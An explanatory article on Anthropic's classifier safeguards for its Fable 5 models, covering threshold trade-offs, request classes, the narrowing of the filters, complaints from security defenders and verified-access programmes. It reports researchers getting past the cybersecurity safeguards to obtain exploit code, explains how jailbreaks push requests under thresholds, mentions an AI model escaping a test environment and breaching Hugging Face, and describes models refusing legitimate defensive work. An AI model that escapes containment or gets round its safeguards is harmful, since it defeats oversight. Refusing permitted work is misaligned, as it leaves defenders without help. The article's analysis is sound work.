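The next day, 12 June, the US government applied export controls to both models after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. The controls barred foreign nationals from accessing the models. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended them for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier.

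In explaining the return, Anthropic said its classifiers are meant to block clearly harmful requests and ambiguous ones, such as a request to look for security flaws that could come from either a defender or an attacker. As a safety margin, they also block requests that are probably harmless, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through.

To see the downside of a margin, suppose harmless cybersecurity requests score 0 on average and harmful ones score 4, and each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

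| Threshold | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15.9% | 0.13% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 1 | 0.13% | 15.9% |
| 0 | 0.003% | 50% |

Lowering the threshold from 2 to 1 prevents 94% of the remaining misses but blocks seven times as many harmless requests. Lowering it to 0 prevents nearly all the rest but blocks half of all harmless requests. Each step down prevents fewer misses than the one before and inconveniences more people.

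The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. If a jailbreak reduces a request's score by 1, a harmful request that would normally score 2.5 scores 1.5, which gets past a threshold of 2 but not a threshold of 1. A weak jailbreak may therefore unlock only requests that the provider would be willing to answer anyway.

Anthropic put the Amazon finding in this category. The technique had led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. If that is right, the miss gave an attacker almost nothing new. Anthropic was judging a failure of its own product, but outsiders can easily check this claim because many of the models it tested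 are widely available.

### Four classes of cybersecurity request

After the relaunch, Anthropic published a list of what its cybersecurity classifiers are supposed to do. It divides requests into four classes:

| Class | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block all |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system), writing exploits, finding flaws that other models can't | Block until Anthropic can limit access to people it trusts |
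| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, analysing malware to see how it works | Allow, with some false alarms |

The classes reflect differences in the harm done by false alarms and by missed misuse. Ransomware has little defensive use, so blocking requests for it does almost no harm to honest users. Penetration testers, on the other hand, do legitimate work with the same methods criminals use to break into systems. Anthropic says the difference is who is doing the work and with whose permission, and a classifier usually can't determine either from the text of a request.

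The boundary for vulnerability finding depends on what rival models can do. A flaw that only Fable 5 could find might give attackers a new means of attack, but if attackers could find the flaw with other tools, defenders benefit when Fable 5 finds it. So Anthropic will have to move the boundary as competing models improve.

Some similar tasks fall into different classes. Debugging malware is prohibited and working out how it functions is benign, but both can begin with a user pasting in the same malicious code. A classifier will make mistakes on cases like these wherever Anthropic sets the threshold.

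### Narrowing the filters

The biology update of 7 August cut fallbacks by 85%, so users could expect far fewer interruptions when they asked about symptoms, lab results or school biology, and doctors could get more help with clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development.

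Those fields are hard to open up because the same work can serve opposite purposes. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. They developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

A reduction of this size doesn't necessarily mean more misses. In the invented example, suppose a better classifier gives harmful requests an average score of 5 instead of 4. The provider can then raise the threshold from 1 to 2 and still miss only 0.13% of harmful requests, while the share of harmless requests it blocks falls from 15.9% to 2.3%, a drop of 86%. Anthropic says its retrained classifier became better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones, though the company published no detection rates.

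The company has also described the 85% in two ways. The August announcement applies it to all biology-related fallbacks, while Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the announcement of the next version, applies it only to false alarms on elementary biology and medical questions. If the second description is correct, the figure doesn't show how much biology-related fallbacks fell overall.

With Fable 5.1, Anthropic also narrowed the cybersecurity filters, and users of Claude Code, its programming tool, could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. Part of this drop came from a policy change that allows Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in software. Anthropic used to count many blocks on such work as correct, so only some of the drop reflects better accuracy. Requests for penetration tests, exploits and scans of compiled programs still go to Opus models. In Fable 5.1's system card,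 Anthropic says the filters produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch but still trigger more readily than those on Opus 5.

Anthropic's benchmark results give a rough idea of how much performance users lose to fallback. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Much of the gap probably comes from tasks that triggered a filter and were passed to Opus 4.8, so the loss is modest on average but larger on those tasks.

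### Complaints from defenders

Security staff often work on the tasks most likely to trigger a filter. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026), a post for Cisco's security research group Talos, is named for the time defenders lose when a model refuses to unscramble malware or explain a working exploit. In its example, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face asked its usual cloud model to help investigate, but the model refused. The company's staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they could run themselves, and the change delayed their response. Bianco says most organisations lack the expertise to switch so quickly, and recommends that they track refusals and keep an alternative model ready.

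techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) describes a more ordinary case. Claude Code found a simple security flaw in a product the writer was responsible for, then the safeguards stopped it partway through the repair. The writer fixed the flaw with another open-weight model, GLM 5.3. By Anthropic's own list, repairing a known flaw is benign, so this was probably a false alarm. The writer also wanted to test whether published attacks could be adapted to work against the product, and that is much closer to the exploit writing that Anthropic means to block.

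Both writers argue that attackers avoid these restrictions by using models without them. If an open model can do the same work, blocking a request prevents little harm but still delays the defender, so the threshold should be higher. Bianco thinks open models have closed most of the gap in reasoning. Anthropic based its restrictions on the belief that Mythos-class models could do things no other available model could. The dispute is largely about how far open models lag behind on particular tasks, which testers can measure.

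The argument is harder to settle for biology, where a single miss might contribute to many deaths and tests can only approximate the real danger. *Review of the CB risk determination*, a critique of Anthropic's chemical and biological assessment of Mythos 5.1, says the company relied largely on subjective evidence and had disclosed no independent evaluation. It calls for outside review. Such a review could support the strict filters or undermine them, and biologists who lose access have good reason to want one.

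### Verified access

Anthropic's main answer to these complaints is to relax the filters for people whose identity and work it has checked. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* offers three levels of access:

| Level | Permitted work | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Individuals and organisations | Two days |
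| Red Team | Penetration testing and writing exploits | Organisations, with up to 75 users | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, with up to 25 users | None |

Verification can lower the probability that a request is harmful. Suppose 1% of exploit requests from unknown users are malicious, compared with 0.01% of those from verified professionals. With the 0.1% threshold from the earlier malware example, a provider should block the requests from unknown users and allow those from professionals, even if the requests are identical. A verified user also has more to lose, because Anthropic knows whom to hold responsible.

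But an intruder who takes over a verified account gets the same freedom. Anthropic therefore requires even organisations with Defense users to use multi-factor authentication and replace API keys at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, it will no longer accept long-lived keys at that level. Some activities stay forbidden at every level, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data.

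Applicants give up some privacy in return. Individuals must show government ID and may have to take a live selfie, which techtipsy resented. The writer also complained about having to give up exemptions from data retention, but this is only partly right. The programme normally requires retention, but organisations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos models can keep it for internal work.

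Verification can also exclude legitimate users. According to an earlier version of the *Cyber Verification Program* page, Anthropic may turn down organisations because of the legal environment they operate in, and is more cautious about those that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. A two-day wait is too long for a company in the middle of a break-in, so security teams need to apply before an emergency. Approved users may still be refused help with permitted work.

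Biologists have a separate Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government. Researchers can apply to it for access to advanced capabilities, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The program relaxes only the biology safeguards, so a vaccine researcher who gets help with virology does not also get help writing exploits.
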